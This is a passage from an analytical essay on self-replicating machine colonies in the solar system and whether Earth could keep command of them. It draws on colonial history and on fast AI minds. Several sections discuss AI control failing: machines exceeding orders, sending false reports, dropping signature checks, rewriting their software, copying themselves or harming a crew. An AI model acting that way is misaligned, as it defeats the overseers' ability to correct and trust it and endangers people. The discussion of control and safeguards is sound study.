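which is 20,000 tonnes. The colony doubles for eight years, reaches 25,600 tonnes, and from then on adds the same 20,000 tonnes every year. After 20 years it weighs about 266,000 tonnes, a four-hundredth of what the doubling formula promised. If a tenth of the machines also wear out each year, it never passes 200,000 tonnes, because at that size the whole shipment goes into replacements.

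Raising closure to 99 per cent lifts the limit to 100,000 tonnes a year, but growth still depends on shipments until closure is complete. Metzger and colleagues found the same problem when they modelled an industry that made everything except its computer chips. The mass of chips it needed grew exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades would cost too much to launch.

This dependence also gives Earth a means of control. Whoever supplies the chips can stop the colony's growth by holding back a cargo ship, and doesn't need a fast radio link to do it. The effect on existing machines is slower. If a tenth of them wear out each year and the colony can't replace any, half are still running after six and a half years, and in the meantime they can do whatever they were doing before. A stockpile would buy the colony more time, and a rival company or government could break the embargo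 by selling it chips. Once the colony can make its own, the control is gone. (Designers could also build limits on copying into the machines themselves.)

Freitas's probe had to make everything itself because a cargo of spare chips would take decades to reach it at another star. Cargo takes days to reach the Moon and usually six to nine months to reach Mars, so full closure is optional, at least on the solar system's nearer worlds, and a colony can grow substantially without it.

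### Four ways to deal with the missing parts

The best-known designs for self-replicating machines in the solar system differ mainly in how they handle the parts that are hardest to make. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, for example, Borgue and Hein (2020) keep importing these parts, while Ellery tries to replace them with simpler ones in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*.

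| Design | Equipment sent from Earth | Hard parts | Time per copy or generation | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA summer study (1980) | 100 tonnes | Make them, or import a few per cent | 1 year, assumed | Designed on paper |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tonnes | Import them at first, then learn to make them | 2 years in the main cases | Simulated in a spreadsheet |
| Borgue and Hein | A 70-kilogram probe, plus parts for its copies | Import them | Not given | Designed on paper |
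| Ellery | One small factory | Replace chips with vacuum tubes | 6 months, estimated | Some motor parts and a simple circuit built |

The NASA factory starts by building its own floor. Five paving robots melt soil into slabs with focused sunlight, while others dig, haul and level the ground. One section separates the soil into elements, another casts and cuts parts, and a third assembles them. Unpacking alone takes a year. A complete description of the factory would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory stick. The hardware is much less certain. Estimates of its power needs range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, and Freitas and Zachary call their figures "only crude estimates". Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledged that such a factory might be uneconomical without a few people on site to deal with unexpected faults.

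Metzger's group, most of them at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, begin with much less. Their first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five diggers, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers, a machine for making solar cells and three humanoid robots. It can't copy itself, so it builds cruder machines from poor alloys. These weigh two and a half times as much as the originals, and they build better machines in turn. The group compare this with starting from the machines of the 1700s and working forward to the present in a few decades. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 per cent in the third generation to 100 per cent in the sixth.

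In this plan, people on Earth operate the robots at first. To cope with the short delay, an operator works in a virtual copy of the scene and the robot repeats the movements on the Moon. The delay to the asteroid belt is too long for this, so the robots become more autonomous with each generation. The industry becomes able to copy itself while it is still close enough to Earth for people to help.

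The spreadsheet's results vary widely with its assumptions. If the printers run at half speed, 12 tonnes from Earth grow into 156 tonnes and 60 robots by the end of the sixth generation. At full speed, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Having sunlight for 40 per cent of each lunar day instead of 70 per cent cuts the growth by more than a factor of ten. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, Earth has to send 83 tonnes. Commercial printers at the time were only about a quarter as fast as the model assumed, which could stretch each generation to ten years, although the group expected casting to be faster. The group's cost estimates leave out developing the technology and paying the operators. The group and its collaborators had worked on more modest hardware, building robotic diggers and testing equipment that extracts oxygen from soil on Mauna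 Kea, a volcano in Hawaii.

Borgue and Hein scale the idea down to a probe the size of a large suitcase with solar panels attached. It would visit asteroids, scoop up metal and organic material, mix them into a printable clay, and assemble copies with a robotic arm. It would make 47 of each copy's 70 kilograms, which they round to 70 per cent. The original probe carries the computers, wiring and solar cells for all its copies, so the copying stops when these run out.

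Making a copy in space saves only 2 kilograms of launch mass. Nearly all of the 47 kilograms is mining and printing equipment that an ordinary probe doesn't need. Without it, the same probe would weigh 25 kilograms, and each copy still needs 23 kilograms from Earth. The first self-copying probe weighs 45 kilograms more than an ordinary one, and on the masses Borgue and Hein list, it would take about 22 copies to recover the difference. They put the break-even point at about 17 copies, or 7 if the probe could make 75 per cent of itself. These figures count only launch costs. A self-copying probe would probably cost more to develop, and there would be no reason to build one for a mission to a handful of asteroids.

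Ellery's group at Carleton University in Ottawa built electric motors with printed cores of plastic and iron particles, and another motor with a printed frame and coils made by a photographic process. The group had not yet printed a whole motor, and people still assembled the motors by hand. For the controls, Ellery proposes vacuum tubes, the glass valves that computers used before transistors, because the Moon has the nickel, tungsten and glass to make them. A circuit of two artificial neurons has steered a small rover around obstacles on a desktop, but the group had not yet printed any electronics.

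Using vacuum tubes makes closure easier but limits the machine's intelligence. Modern AI systems run on chips with billions of transistors, made in the most complicated factories on Earth, and could not run on vacuum tubes made on the Moon. For some time, a machine in space might be able to make all of its parts or run an advanced AI, but not both. The argument that machines could escape Earth's command depends on having both abilities in the same place, or at least on a colony with its own chip industry. Metzger's sixth generation would have such an industry, though its first chips would be less dense than those made on Earth.

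Designers face a similar choice over energy. Because uranium is so scarce in asteroids, Borgue and Hein rely on solar power and keep their probe within the solar system. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests that machines could build nuclear reactors from lunar materials, modelled on Britain's early Magnox power stations. An industry with reactors would not depend on sunlight, but its machines would also have to copy the reactor and its fuel plant.

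### What anyone has made so far

The MOXIE instrument on the Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, the most that people have manufactured from local material on another world. Spacecraft have collected similarly small amounts of material from asteroids. Japan's Hayabusa2 brought back about 5 grams from Ryugu, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back about 122 grams from Bennu.

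Engineers have done more with simulated lunar soil on Earth. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, announced in 2023 that it had melted this soil, extracted iron, silicon and aluminium with an electric current, and used the products to make solar cells, their glass covers and wire. In 2025 it said that the design had passed a critical review and that it planned a test under simulated lunar conditions for 2026. Borgue and Hein would bring solar cells from Earth, so making them from local soil could remove one important import, although Blue Origin's equipment for making the cells came from ordinary factories.

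3D printers also already work in orbit, though on a small scale. Borgue and Hein report that the International Space Station has had a printer for plastic parts since 2016, and that in the same year the company Planetary Resources showed a small object printed on Earth from meteorite metal. In 2024 a machine that Airbus built for the European Space Agency printed the first metal part on the station, using steel wire brought from Earth. The station's printers show that printing works without gravity, but none of these machines mines its own material or makes another printer.

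Governments and companies now have plans for lunar industry, mostly for its first stages. *A vision for industry on the Moon*, a blog article from Space Settlement Progress, reports that a US executive order calls for the first elements of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030. It also describes LunA-10, an American programme to plan the power, communications and other services of a lunar economy. China's Chang'e-8 mission, due around the end of the decade, will test making bricks from lunar soil. In February 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, a phrase that does not specify how much of the growth would depend on rocket deliveries.

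### Cheaper rockets instead

The alternative is to keep the factories on Earth and make rockets cheaper. Earth already has chip plants, bearing factories and people who can repair them. If freight is cheap enough, a settlement can order what it needs and do without self-replicating machines.

Delivering cargo to the Moon still costs about a million dollars per kilogram, according to Space Settlement Progress, which is 25 times what Metzger's figures imply for the launches alone. At that price, Metzger's 12 tonnes would cost $12 billion to deliver and his 41 tonnes $41 billion. His group expected SpaceX's Falcon Heavy to carry cargo to low orbit for $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram, which would reduce the launch cost for 12 tonnes to about $70 million to $115 million. Most of the gap between the two estimates is the cost of everything after the launch, especially the lander.

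Whether cheap freight is enough depends on what colonising the solar system means. At $1,000 per kilogram delivered, a base of 1,000 tonnes costs $1 billion in freight. A city of a million tonnes, which is Musk's estimate for a self-sufficient settlement on Mars, costs $1 trillion, or $100 billion if the price falls to $100 per kilogram. Governments and large companies could pay such sums over some decades. At $1,000 per kilogram, the 105 million tonnes that a yearly doubling yields would cost about $105 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy. Cheap rockets could therefore be enough to settle the Moon and Mars on a modest scale, but not to move an industry the size of Earth's, let alone to dismantle Mercury and build a Dyson swarm.

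A settlement can also make heavy, simple things locally without copying its machines. A 100-tonne plant that makes its own mass in water, oxygen, bricks or metal beams each year produces 2,000 tonnes in 20 years, and ten such plants produce 20,000 tonnes. Space Settlement Progress' *Lunar-derived propellant fueling a cislunar economy may be competitive with Earth* discusses Metzger's study of rocket propellant made from lunar ice, a product that needs no self-replicating factory. The National Space Society's *New in the NSS Space Settlement Journal* summarises Dave Dietzler's paper on an "industrial seed" for the Moon, which starts from the high cost of launching cargo. Making goods this way gives slower growth than doubling, but it can begin before anyone solves the closure problem.

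Ellery argues that replication would win as an investment. Investors discount future income, because money later is worth less to them than money now. If B is the income in year i, C the cost and r the discount rate, the present value of a project is the sum over all its years of

(B − C) / (1 + r)^i.

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about 15 cents today, which counts heavily against slow space projects. An ordinary factory earns roughly the same amount each year, so its later income adds little to its present value. A factory that copies itself earns more each year, and if its income grows faster than the discount rate, the later years add more to its present value than the early ones. At 10 per cent, that requires a doubling time of less than about seven years. A lunar factory that doubled yearly would easily meet this condition, but Freitas's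 interstellar factory would not.

Ellery's own example is far more optimistic. Each machine makes two copies every six months, so the population triples each time, giving about two million machines in roughly six years. If each machine made only one copy every six months, 13 generations would give 8,192. He also estimates that a prototype would take six years and cost $12 million to $15 million, and that a version that could fly would take another two or three years. By comparison, NASA spent about $2.7 billion on Perseverance, a rover that cannot copy itself. Ellery gave these estimates in 2017, when he also reported that his group had failed to attract investors. A prototype started that year would have been due in 2023.

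The calculation also assumes that somebody will buy the output. Two million factories on the Moon would produce far more metal than anyone there could use, and the price would fall. Ellery accepts that material goods would be far from their customers and suggests selling energy instead, which solar power satellites would beam to Earth as microwaves. That market is large, but the satellites would have to compete with solar panels on the ground.

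Cheap launch also weakens the case for making the last few per cent of a colony's machinery in space. If delivery costs $1,000 per kilogram and the colony makes 95 per cent of its own mass, freight adds only $50 to each kilogram of new machinery. A lunar chip plant would be worth building only if it cost less than the freight it saved. Freitas and Zachary concluded in 1981 that it might be more economical to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest. A company that owned both the chip plants on Earth and the mines on the Moon would have little reason to go further, but a government that feared an embargo might pay for the colony to make everything itself.

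## Can Earth keep command over machines that hear from it late?

To command a distant machine, people on Earth have to send it orders, find out what it did, and make it comply if it refuses. Radio delay adds only hours to the first two steps, but the third may require sending a ship, which takes months or years.

| World | Longest time for an order to arrive | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.4 seconds | About 3 days |
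| Mars | 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months |
| Jupiter | 54 minutes | 5 years (Juno) |
| Saturn | 92 minutes | Nearly 7 years (Cassini) |
| Neptune | 4.3 hours | 12 years (Voyager 2, which flew past without stopping) |

Even a six-month flight to Mars takes about 12,000 times as long as a radio signal. If machines there refused an order, a ship sent in response might not reach them for nearly three years, because Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight only every 26 months. Radio would still be 3,000 times faster than a ship averaging 100 kilometres a second, which is more than six times Voyager 2's present speed. Such a ship could cover the greatest distance to Mars in 46 days and reach Neptune in a year and a half.

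In the age of sail, letters and soldiers crossed the sea at the same speed. By the 1870s, the telegraph could carry an order from London to India within hours, while troops still needed weeks. A colony on Mars would be in a similar position, because radio orders would arrive quickly but any force sent to back them up would take months. Even an order would take six years to reach Barnard's Star, so warnings about starships apply poorly to command within the solar system.

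Finding out what a machine did can take longer than the radio delay. NASA's New Horizons flew past Pluto in July 2015, and its radio link was so slow that the last data from the encounter reached Earth 15 months later. The machine might also send a false report. A space telescope with a ten-metre mirror couldn't separate features less than about 36 kilometres apart at Jupiter, so it might detect the heat of a very large factory but would miss a small one. A camera orbiting the colony would show much more detail. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter already picks out objects about a metre across, and people could use a similar camera to check the machines' reports as long as the machines on the ground didn't control it.

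### Conquest without orders

Empires often had trouble controlling distant agents. The political scientist Nicholas Anderson studies inadvertent expansion, in which officers, officials or traders at the edge of an empire seize foreign territory without orders and the capital then keeps it. In *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, Anderson (2022) found that nearly a quarter of cases of great-power expansion began this way. His book *Inadvertent Expansion* gives the full evidence.

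Anderson treats these seizures as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) hands decisions to another (the agent) that both knows more and has different aims. Slow messages leave the principal knowing less, but they don't by themselves give the agent different aims.

To build his dataset, Anderson looked for every successful expansion by a great power between 1816 and 2014. He counted a case only if the power used coercion, took foreign land that somebody else inhabited or claimed, and meant to keep it. That gave him 258 cases. He classed a case as intentional if leaders in the capital had approved it in advance, and as inadvertent only if one primary source or two secondary sources showed that they hadn't.

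Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55 (22 per cent) were inadvertent. He also recorded whether each territory had a telegraph station at the time. The numbers below follow from his totals.

| | Telegraph station | No telegraph station |
|---|---|---|
| Capital approved in advance | 121 | 75 |
| Agents acted without approval | 10 | 45 |
| Share without approval | 8% | 38% |

Places with a telegraph also tended to be nearer the capital, and agents seized them in later years. When Anderson adjusted for date, distance, war, the strength of the state and several other factors, the gap narrowed from 30 percentage points to 23. Distance from the capital made no measurable difference after these adjustments. That is some evidence that slow communication mattered more than remoteness itself, although a telegraph station might also have been a sign that the capital was already paying attention to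 a place.

Even without a telegraph, leaders in the capital had approved 62 per cent of the expansions in advance. We also can't work out from these figures how often agents disobeyed, because Anderson didn't count officials who never attempted a seizure. He also left out failed attempts, since historians seldom record a seizure that the capital quietly reversed. He suspects that the true number of seizures was higher, because embarrassed governments hid some of them.

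### Napier in Sind

In late January 1843 Charles Napier, a major general serving the British East India Company, set out with 3,000 men to seize Sind, in what is now Pakistan. Anderson writes that Napier acted without authorisation. He defeated the local rulers' armies on 18 February, went on to Hyderabad, and declared the region British. Sind was about the size of New York State and had nearly two million inhabitants.

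According to Anderson, it took about four months in 1852 to send a message from London to Burma and get a reply. Mail from Sind may have been quicker, but suppose it also took two months each way. A letter sent on the day Napier set out would have reached London in late March, more than a month after the battle. If ministers had answered at once, their order to stop would have reached him in late May.

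If messages had taken only as long as a radio signal takes to reach Neptune, the same ministers could have exchanged nearly 60 with Napier between his departure and the battle, and would have had a chance to forbid the attack.

The Company's directors condemned the conquest and called for the return of the territory, and the prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called Napier's actions "unconscionable folly". But his cabinet kept Sind because it decided that giving the place up would do more harm than holding it. Slow mail doesn't explain that decision, since an order to withdraw would have arrived within a couple of months.

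Anderson finds the same pressures in many other cases. Money and lives have already gone into the conquest, the public sides with its own soldiers, and retreat looks humiliating. Agents knowingly exploited these pressures. When Cecil Rhodes set out to take what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that the government would find it harder to abandon them.

A mining machine that built a refinery on Ceres without permission would put its owners in a similar position. They might be angry, but they would have a working refinery and would earn nothing by dismantling it. If they kept everything it built without permission, the machine could gradually gain a good deal of freedom without defying an order to stop.

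Governments did hand some places back. Anderson describes how France returned Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, in 1874 for fear of how Germany and Britain might react, and how Russia gave up the Ili region in 1881 to avoid a war with China, after occupying it for nearly ten years. An empty asteroid has no army and perhaps no powerful neighbour, so its owners would have less reason to reverse a seizure. (It would not count in Anderson's data at all unless somebody had claimed it first.)

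### Control after the telegraph

Shortly before one of his agents conquered Zululand in 1879, Britain's colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." A telegraph would have helped, but Anderson explains why it couldn't have given Hicks Beach full control. The man at the frontier still wrote the reports, so he could choose what his superiors knew. He could also ignore their instructions, and Thomas Robert Bugeaud, a French commander in Algeria, advised officers to burn theirs "so as to avoid the temptation of reading them".

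In the ten unauthorised seizures where a telegraph was available, something other than slow messages went wrong. The Japanese army in Manchuria invaded the region in 1931 without its government's approval. Tokyo could reach the army by wire, but civilian ministers had little authority over it. One prime minister lost office, the next was assassinated, and Japan kept Manchuria. When the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio seized the port of Fiume after the First World War, much of the Italian military helped him against direct orders from Rome.

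The problem has persisted even where soldiers could telephone the capital. Anderson cites data from Dan Altman and Melissa Lee suggesting that soldiers acted without orders from civilian superiors in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950. Most of these were small land grabs by weaker states. In 1984, for example, Thailand's army chief ordered troops to take a few disputed villages on the border with Laos, apparently without his prime minister's approval. The one-in-five figure isn't comparable with the earlier 22 per cent, because it includes failed attempts.

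The East India Company kept some control over its officers in Bengal despite very long delays. A ship from London took about half a year to get there, so a question and its answer took about a year. In 1757 the officers deposed the ruler of Bengal long before anyone in London could have told them not to. But they still worked for the Company, and London could end their careers.

Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that the threat of dismissal held this arrangement together. The Company's servants used its resources to trade for themselves, and they could lose that trade if they were dismissed. The Company could therefore punish people it could not supervise, even if the punishment came a year late. Salaries and the bonds servants posted before they started did little to keep them in line. But servants with their own businesses had reason to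 put those first.

A machine has no private fortune to lose. The closest Earth could come to dismissing one would be to stop sending chips to its colony, which could work only while the colony couldn't make its own.

### Where the comparison with empires fails

Radio is much faster than a nineteenth-century letter. When a Russian explorer annexed the Amur region in 1850, Saint Petersburg had to wait at least five months for his reply to a message, about 400 times the longest radio round trip to Neptune. For ordinary decisions made at human speed, a colony anywhere among the planets would be closer to the telegraph column of Anderson's table than to the other column.

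Engineers can also choose what kind of agent they send. Colonial governments with thousands of remote, unpopular posts to fill often took whoever was willing to go. A company could test one machine for years, then send copies of it everywhere. It could have the machine record every decision, and build it without the desire for promotion or glory that drove many colonial officers. Some other motives would be harder to remove. Officers also expanded because they saw valuable territory or felt threatened, and a machine assigned to keep a mine running could have reason to seize a neighbour's ice.

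Copies also share their faults. Napier's march didn't cause every other officer in the empire to march, but if testers missed a flaw in a mining machine, every site that ran the same software might have it.

Anderson's disobedient agents offered the land they took to the capital, which kept it. Few of them wanted a country of their own. His data therefore support the claim that distant agents will exceed their orders, but they are much weaker evidence that such agents will break away.

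The history of Britain's colonies gives little support to the idea that communication delay causes independence. Britain lost thirteen American colonies in 1783 but kept Canada, which was about as far away by sea. It also kept Australia, where letters took several months to arrive. India became independent in 1947, when a message from London could arrive within seconds. Colonies broke away because people there wanted to govern themselves and Britain was unable or unwilling to do what was needed to hold them. Slow ships made holding them harder, but the length of the delay doesn't predict which colonies left.

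### When minds run fast

These comparisons assume that the agent thinks at about human speed. A computer mind might run much faster, and then the same delay would seem longer to it. If the mind runs k times as fast as a person, a wait for instructions feels as long as

k × (2D/c + T),

where 2D/c is again the round-trip radio delay and T the time people take to decide. The table leaves T out.

| Round trip | Human speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
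|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway round the Earth and back | 0.13 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 1.5 days |
| Moon | 2.7 seconds | 45 minutes | 31 days |
| Mars | 44 minutes | 31 days | 84 years |
| Neptune | 8 hours | 11 months | About 910 years |

To an AI running at 1,000 times human speed, Mars would feel about a month from Earth and Neptune most of a year. This is the best argument that radio delays of minutes or hours could matter as much as the delays in old empires did.

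In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson writes about emulated minds, or "ems", which are software copies of human brains. He assumes that ems would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed and expects them to crowd into a few dense cities, partly to avoid delays. If a fifth of a second is the longest pause a person can ignore, two ems running at that speed would have to be within about 30 kilometres of each other to talk comfortably.

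Jacob Cannell called the effect "subjective relativity" in a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, and thought fast minds far apart would diverge. He also argued that they would have little economic reason to spread into space, because they could multiply much sooner by improving their computers than by travelling. If he is right, the minds most affected by delay are the least likely to found distant colonies, at least until computers stop improving.

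Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019) is about what he calls time compression. Computers can still become much faster, but communication can't, because signals already travel at the speed of light. He warns that people may lose control of processes that change too quickly for them to follow.

That danger doesn't depend much on distance. Suppose people on Earth spend a day considering a question from a machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast as they do. To the machine, that day lasts two years and nine months. If it is on Mars, the radio delay adds another month. If it were in the next building, it would still wait two years and nine months. Its supervisors would also have little hope of reading its records, since it would produce years' worth of thought each day.

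If an equally fast AI supervised from Earth, deliberation would take less time, and most of the remaining wait would be radio delay. But people would still have to keep command of that AI.

A faster mind doesn't make mines or ships work faster. A furnace takes just as long to melt a tonne of rock when the AI running it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, so that an hour feels like six weeks. An industry that doubles every year grows by about 0.06 per cent in the eight hours a signal takes to reach Neptune and return. The AI may spend what feels like eleven months planning a rebellion in that time, but it will have almost exactly the same equipment as when it started.

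It could still use that equipment to rewrite its own software, copy itself onto any computer within reach, or shut off the air to a human crew before anyone on Earth knew. A fast AI in charge of people therefore needs limits that work on site, such as a separate system that can stop it. These limits are less urgent at an unoccupied mine, where most of the things the AI could build would take weeks or months.

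It would also need few messages if it accepted the policy it had been given. An instruction to mine nickel, stay off the neighbouring asteroid and leave the radio receiver alone doesn't go out of date because the machine has had a long time to think. The events that call for new instructions, such as a broken furnace or a new customer, happen in the slow physical world. (Whether the machine would keep the same aims through all that thinking is a separate question.)

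### When delay alone would be enough

Suppose a colony has the same aims as its owners, reports honestly and obeys every order it receives. Radio delay alone could make it independent only if orders arrived too late to matter. That would happen only if the colony's situation kept changing greatly within a signal's round trip, in ways that earlier instructions hadn't covered.

A rough test of Earth's command is how much a colony grows while it waits for an answer. A colony that doubles every year would grow by 0.07 per cent during the 8.7 hours a radio signal takes to travel to Neptune and back. Its owners would know its size almost exactly when they wrote an order, and the order would still fit when it arrived. At Barnard's Star, where the round trip takes 11.8 years, the same colony would grow about 3,600-fold before it got an answer, and nobody on Earth could sensibly manage it. A colony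 at Neptune would have to double in less than an hour to grow that much during its own wait. Delay alone could therefore make a fast-growing colony at another star independent, but probably not one in the solar system.

Fast minds weaken this conclusion but do not overturn it. A colony at Neptune that thought 1,000 times faster than humans would experience the wait for an answer from Earth as about as long as the East India Company's employees in Bengal waited for one from London. It would make nearly all its own decisions and might surprise its owners in unwelcome ways. The Company's employees did the same but stayed in its service, partly because the Company could still take away something they wanted.

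A colony is much harder to control once its goals differ from its owners' and it no longer needs anything from them. The flight time then matters more than the radio delay. Suppose such a colony on Mars refuses an order and its industry keeps doubling every year. If a ship leaves at once and takes six months, the industry will be 1.4 times as large when it arrives as when the order was sent. If the ship has to wait for the planets to line up, the industry could be 7.5 times as large. At Neptune, after a twelve-year flight, it would be about 4,000 times as large, provided the colony had found enough power to keep growing that far from the Sun.

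## Would the machines' goals change as they multiply?

A colony that refuses an order must somehow have acquired aims that its makers didn't intend. That could happen in four ways:

- Copying errors: a random fault alters the stored description as one machine copies it for the next, and the alteration happens to affect the goals.
- Natural selection: some variants copy themselves faster than others, so their goals become common.
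- Learning: a machine changes its own memory, rules or software after launch.
- An original flaw: the first machine already has the wrong goal, and every copy inherits it exactly.

Writers on interstellar probes disagree about how likely the machines' goals are to change. Michaud, a former American diplomat, suggested in 2013 that a probe's mind might change by "connecting data in new ways" or through radiation damage on the journey. Axel Kowald, who studies ageing at Newcastle University, wrote that probes would "never change their minds or question their mission". But he also proposed a model in which the copying process goes wrong.

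### When copies of copies wear out

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) offers an explanation from cell biology for why no alien probe has been found in the asteroid belt. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If they make too many errors, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a critical level of accuracy, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a steady level.

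A factory that makes its own machine tools has a similar problem, because a slightly crooked lathe cuts parts for a more crooked one. Kowald describes the condition of the machines in generation n as

S(n) = qⁿ,

where q is the share of its quality that a machine passes on. The time needed to build a copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − Sd),

where k sets the overall speed and Sd is the condition below which copying fails. He assumes that each generation loses 5 per cent (q = 0.95), that copying fails at 10 per cent (Sd = 0.1), and that the first copy takes 500 years, which makes k 425. The formulas then give these figures.

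| Generation | Condition | Time to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 years |
| 10 | 60% | 850 years |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 years |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 years |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 years |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 years |
| 45 | 9.9% | Never |

With stars five light-years apart, the probes can never get further than 225 light-years from home.

The model's conclusion is built into its assumptions, since any copying accuracy q below one eventually leads to collapse. Kowald accepts this and calls it a toy model. He concedes that engineers could build a probe that stays above the critical accuracy, as cells do, but argues that nobody would want to. In his view, extra inspections and finer tools slow the copying, and beings who live a few thousand years at most have little reason to pay for visits to stars that their probes would take 40,000 years to reach.

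Within the solar system the collapse would hardly matter, because 20 doublings are enough to turn a 100-tonne factory into 105 million tonnes. If the first copy took one year and Kowald's other figures held, 20 generations would take 38 years, compared with 20 years if every copy took one year. The owners could also have the original factory keep making copies, so that most machines are only a few generations from the first. They could ship accurate gauges from Earth to Mars within months.

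Kowald's model also has little to do with goals. He stresses that the decay happens "without a single bit being changed" in the ship's computers. The decay ends with a machine that can't copy itself, which is useless to its owners but no threat to them. Random errors would normally have to alter the stored description to change what a machine is trying to do.

### Checking the description

The description of NASA's lunar factory ran to 272 billion bits. If copying got one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, about 270 in a million factories would have a faulty description. Most of the errors would do nothing or break something, but a few might alter a goal.

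Engineers already have a remedy for copying errors. A program computes a short number, called a fingerprint, from the whole file, and any random change to the file produces an unrelated number. Before starting a new machine, its parent compares the fingerprint of the new description with that of the old one. If they differ, the parent discards the copy and makes another.

With a fingerprint 256 bits long, a randomly altered file has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, of matching by luck. Now suppose that the machines make 10²⁰ copies, which at 100 tonnes each would outweigh the Earth, and that a fault damages every single description. The expected number of damaged descriptions that get past the check is

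10²⁰ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁷.

That is zero for any practical purpose.

The parent also needs an intact original to copy from. If it keeps three stores and takes the majority value for each bit, an error survives only when two stores are wrong at the same bit. At one error in 10¹⁵ bits, that would happen about once in 10¹⁸ copies if the faults are independent. More elaborate error-correcting codes do better. According to a comment in *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually*, a LessWrong discussion, a little extra overhead would probably prevent any errors "before the end of the universe".

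*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) compares the copying of probes with cell division. Exploring the whole galaxy would take about 1,000 generations and 4 × 10¹¹ factories, whereas the cells of one human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime. Some of those divisions go wrong, and a cancer is a line of cells that has escaped control and keeps copying itself, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. But cells have nothing like a 256-bit check on their whole genome, and the solar system would need far fewer generations than the galaxy.

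*Deconfusing AI and evolution*, another LessWrong discussion, contains a harder objection, that whatever corrects errors needs its own corrector, which needs another in turn. If a fault made the checking program approve every file, later errors would pass unnoticed. Using several checkers solves this for random faults. If each of three checkers fails once in a million copies, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in 10¹⁸ copies. A mistake in their shared design could defeat all three at once, but that flaw would be present from the start, and careful copying wouldn't remove it.

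### What the check misses

The fingerprint covers only the file, so it can't reveal faults in the hardware. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, a writer on nanotechnology, that a badly made robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, "even with an unchanged blueprint". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A faulty distance sensor, passed from one generation to the next, could make diggers cross into a neighbour's territory even though their instructions still prohibited it. Measuring the machines would reveal this fault, which a software check would miss.

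Variation in hardware also makes it harder to prevent learning. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben want to stop their proposed lunar machines from evolving by protecting the description with error-correcting codes. They also want to stop the machines from learning by fixing the strengths of the connections in their neural networks before launch. But the networks are printed circuits, and no two come out quite the same, so each needs some adjustment to work properly. Ellery and Eiben admit that this puts them in a "quandary", because a machine that can adjust its own circuits can learn.

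A simple fingerprint doesn't stop deliberate changes either, since whoever rewrites the file can compute a new fingerprint to match. Digital signatures are a better defence. Earth keeps a secret key, and the machines accept only files signed with it. Barlow would like his probes to accept updates but notes that this leaves colonies more exposed to mutations and computer viruses. Signatures reduce that risk but don't remove it, because somebody might steal the key. A machine that builds its own computers could also leave out the part that checks signatures, although it would need a reason to.

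Learning is the largest gap, because a machine's memory is supposed to change and so can't be checked against an original. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies agents whose underlying AI model stays fixed and which change only through the records they keep of past tasks. A check on the model would find no changes, however much the agent's behaviour had shifted. Designers could prevent machines from passing on what they had learned by giving each new one a blank memory. But each new factory would then have to rediscover how to refine the local ore, so owners in a hurry would probably let it inherit its parent's experience.

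### When natural selection would act

Suppose one variant of a factory skips a safety inspection, copies itself 10 per cent faster as a result, and builds copies that skip it too. Such factories will become more common even if nobody planned it. This selection happens because the machines vary, copies inherit the variation, and the variation affects how fast they copy, so removing any one of these conditions stops it.

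Without variation, factories on rich sites still multiply faster than those on poor sites, but they all have the same design, so the population's goals don't change. Without inheritance, a factory with a broken sensor might skip inspections, but it builds its offspring from a sound description, so they inspect as usual. Without different rates of copying, for example if Earth gave every factory enough chips for exactly one copy a year, a variant can pass on its habit but doesn't multiply faster because of it. The habit might still spread a little by luck.

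Error checks remove most random variation. Building all the machines at one central plant, another of Ellery and Eiben's proposals, would remove differences in copying rate, because the machines in the field wouldn't copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle also advise against letting machines exchange parts of their designs, as living things do through sex, and they favour brittle designs, in which a small change produces a machine that doesn't work. Brittleness suits mechanical parts better than neural networks, because small changes to a network usually leave it working, with slightly different behaviour.

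Selection also takes time. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Perry Metzger (not the Metzger of the lunar spreadsheet), who thought getting rid of Darwinian evolution was "like trying to get rid of gravitation" as long as resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replies that one has to ask how strong the selection is.

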